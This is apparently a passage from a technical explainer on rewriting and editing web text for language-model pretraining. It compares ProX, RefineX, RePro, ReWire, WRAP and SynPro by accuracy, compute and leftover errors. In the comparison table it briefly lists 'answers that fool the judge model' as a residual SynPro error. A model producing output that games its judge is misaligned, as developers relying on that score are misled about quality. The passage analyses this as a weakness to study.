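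The replacement operation in ProX can still introduce an error, for example by changing one number into another, though ProX rarely adds words. Bi and colleagues counted at most 0.32 new words per 1,000 tokens. Their own method, RefineX, avoids such errors because it can only delete text. Large models often make mistakes when asked to write editing programs, so Bi and colleagues instead used cleaned pages written by Qwen2.5-72B. A program found the smallest set of insertions, replacements and deletions that would turn each original into its cleaned version, then kept only the deletions. They trained a 600-million-parameter model on about 2 million of these examples, and it added no words.

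The benefit to the trained model was modest. Models with 750 million parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, averaged 41.6 per cent accuracy with raw text, 42.4 with ProX's edits within pages and 42.9 with RefineX. On pages selected by ProX's filter, the figures were 42.0, 43.5 and 44.7, in the same order. These margins are small for single training runs, but RefineX beat ProX's edits on all six versions of the corpus, and again with 350-million-parameter models.

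A model that can only delete words can't invent new ones, but it can still produce false statements. The sleep passage ends with "The researchers said the trial was too small to show whether the drug works." If a model deletes "trial was too small to show whether the", the sentence becomes "The researchers said the drug works." The remaining words are all from the source and in their original order, but the researchers did not say this. A search for new words, names or numbers would miss the error.

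Bi and colleagues did not count errors of this kind, but they measured whether editing made pages worse. DataMan's score fell for 8.2 per cent of the pages that started with the top mark and for 4.6 per cent of those that started with a middle score. RefineX also deleted all the text from 20 per cent of the pages rated 2 out of 5. Many of these were probably worthless, though some may have contained a usable paragraph. Deletion can't correct spelling mistakes or false statements in the source.

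Yu and Xiong directly compared editing with rewriting, using models of 2.8 billion parameters. Models trained on the original text alone scored 0.354. WRAP's loosely controlled paraphrases lowered the score to 0.340, ProX's cautious edits raised it slightly to 0.357, and RePro's trained rewriter did best, at 0.367.

### Keeping the originals in the mixture

Both of Yu and Xiong's systems train on originals alongside the rewrites. In the 400-million-parameter set-up, good original pages alone scored 0.190, RePro's rewrites alone scored 0.202, and the two together scored 0.217. ReWire's text scored 0.187 alone, slightly worse than the originals, and 0.201 when mixed with them. Originals thus make up for part of what a less faithful rewriter loses, and they also protect against model collapse.

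The originals also supply a correct copy of any fact the rewriter misstates, but only when the original of the same page is in the mixture. SynPro always includes it. RePro includes only the originals that passed its quality filter, and nearly two-thirds of the rewrites that passed came from pages that had failed. If the rewriter misstates a fact from one of those pages, the mixture may not contain the correct version. Using only rewrites of rejected pages still gave 0.211, so much of RePro's benefit comes from pages whose originals are missing from the mixture. A developer should check the rewrites of those pages most strictly.

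### Cost, format and remaining errors

The approaches differ in how many hours of processor time they need, what they can produce and which errors remain. An A100 is an older and slower processor than an H100.

| Approach | Processor time | Formats | Errors most likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 2,095 H100 hours (WRAP) or 63,360 (ReWire) for 72 billion tokens | Any | Added claims and summarising |
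| RePro | 727 or 1,728 H100 hours for 72 billion tokens, including training the rewriter | The same kind of text as the source | Small changes of wording, numbers or certainty |
| SynPro | 118 H100 hours for 2.2 billion tokens over three rounds, including training the rewriter | Rephrased text, questions and answers | Answers that fool the judge model |
| ProX | About 192 A100 hours for 60 billion tokens | The source's own | Lost text and wrong replacements |
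| RefineX | 12,480 H800 hours once, to make the teaching examples | The source's own | Deletions that change the meaning |

Training a rewriter takes little compute compared with running it. RePro's 1-billion-parameter rewriter took 29 of the 727 hours to train, and running it took a third as much compute as running WRAP's 7-billion-parameter model. RefineX needs the most compute up front, but its programs are only about 3 to 7 per cent as long as the pages they edit, so each further page takes little compute. In SynPro, making the rewrites took 19 per cent of the total processor time for the 1.1-billion-parameter model, and that share falls as the trained model gets larger.

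None of these systems writes stories or dialogues. RePro's structure reward would penalize the scene with Maya and Tom for no longer looking like a report, and an editing program couldn't create it. Yu and Xiong suggest a checklist as a future reward, which would suit stories well. For the sleep passage, the checklist could contain the source's eight claims. The story would gain a point for each claim it keeps correctly and lose points for each unsupported statement about the trial. Invented details such as Maya's tea would not affect the score.
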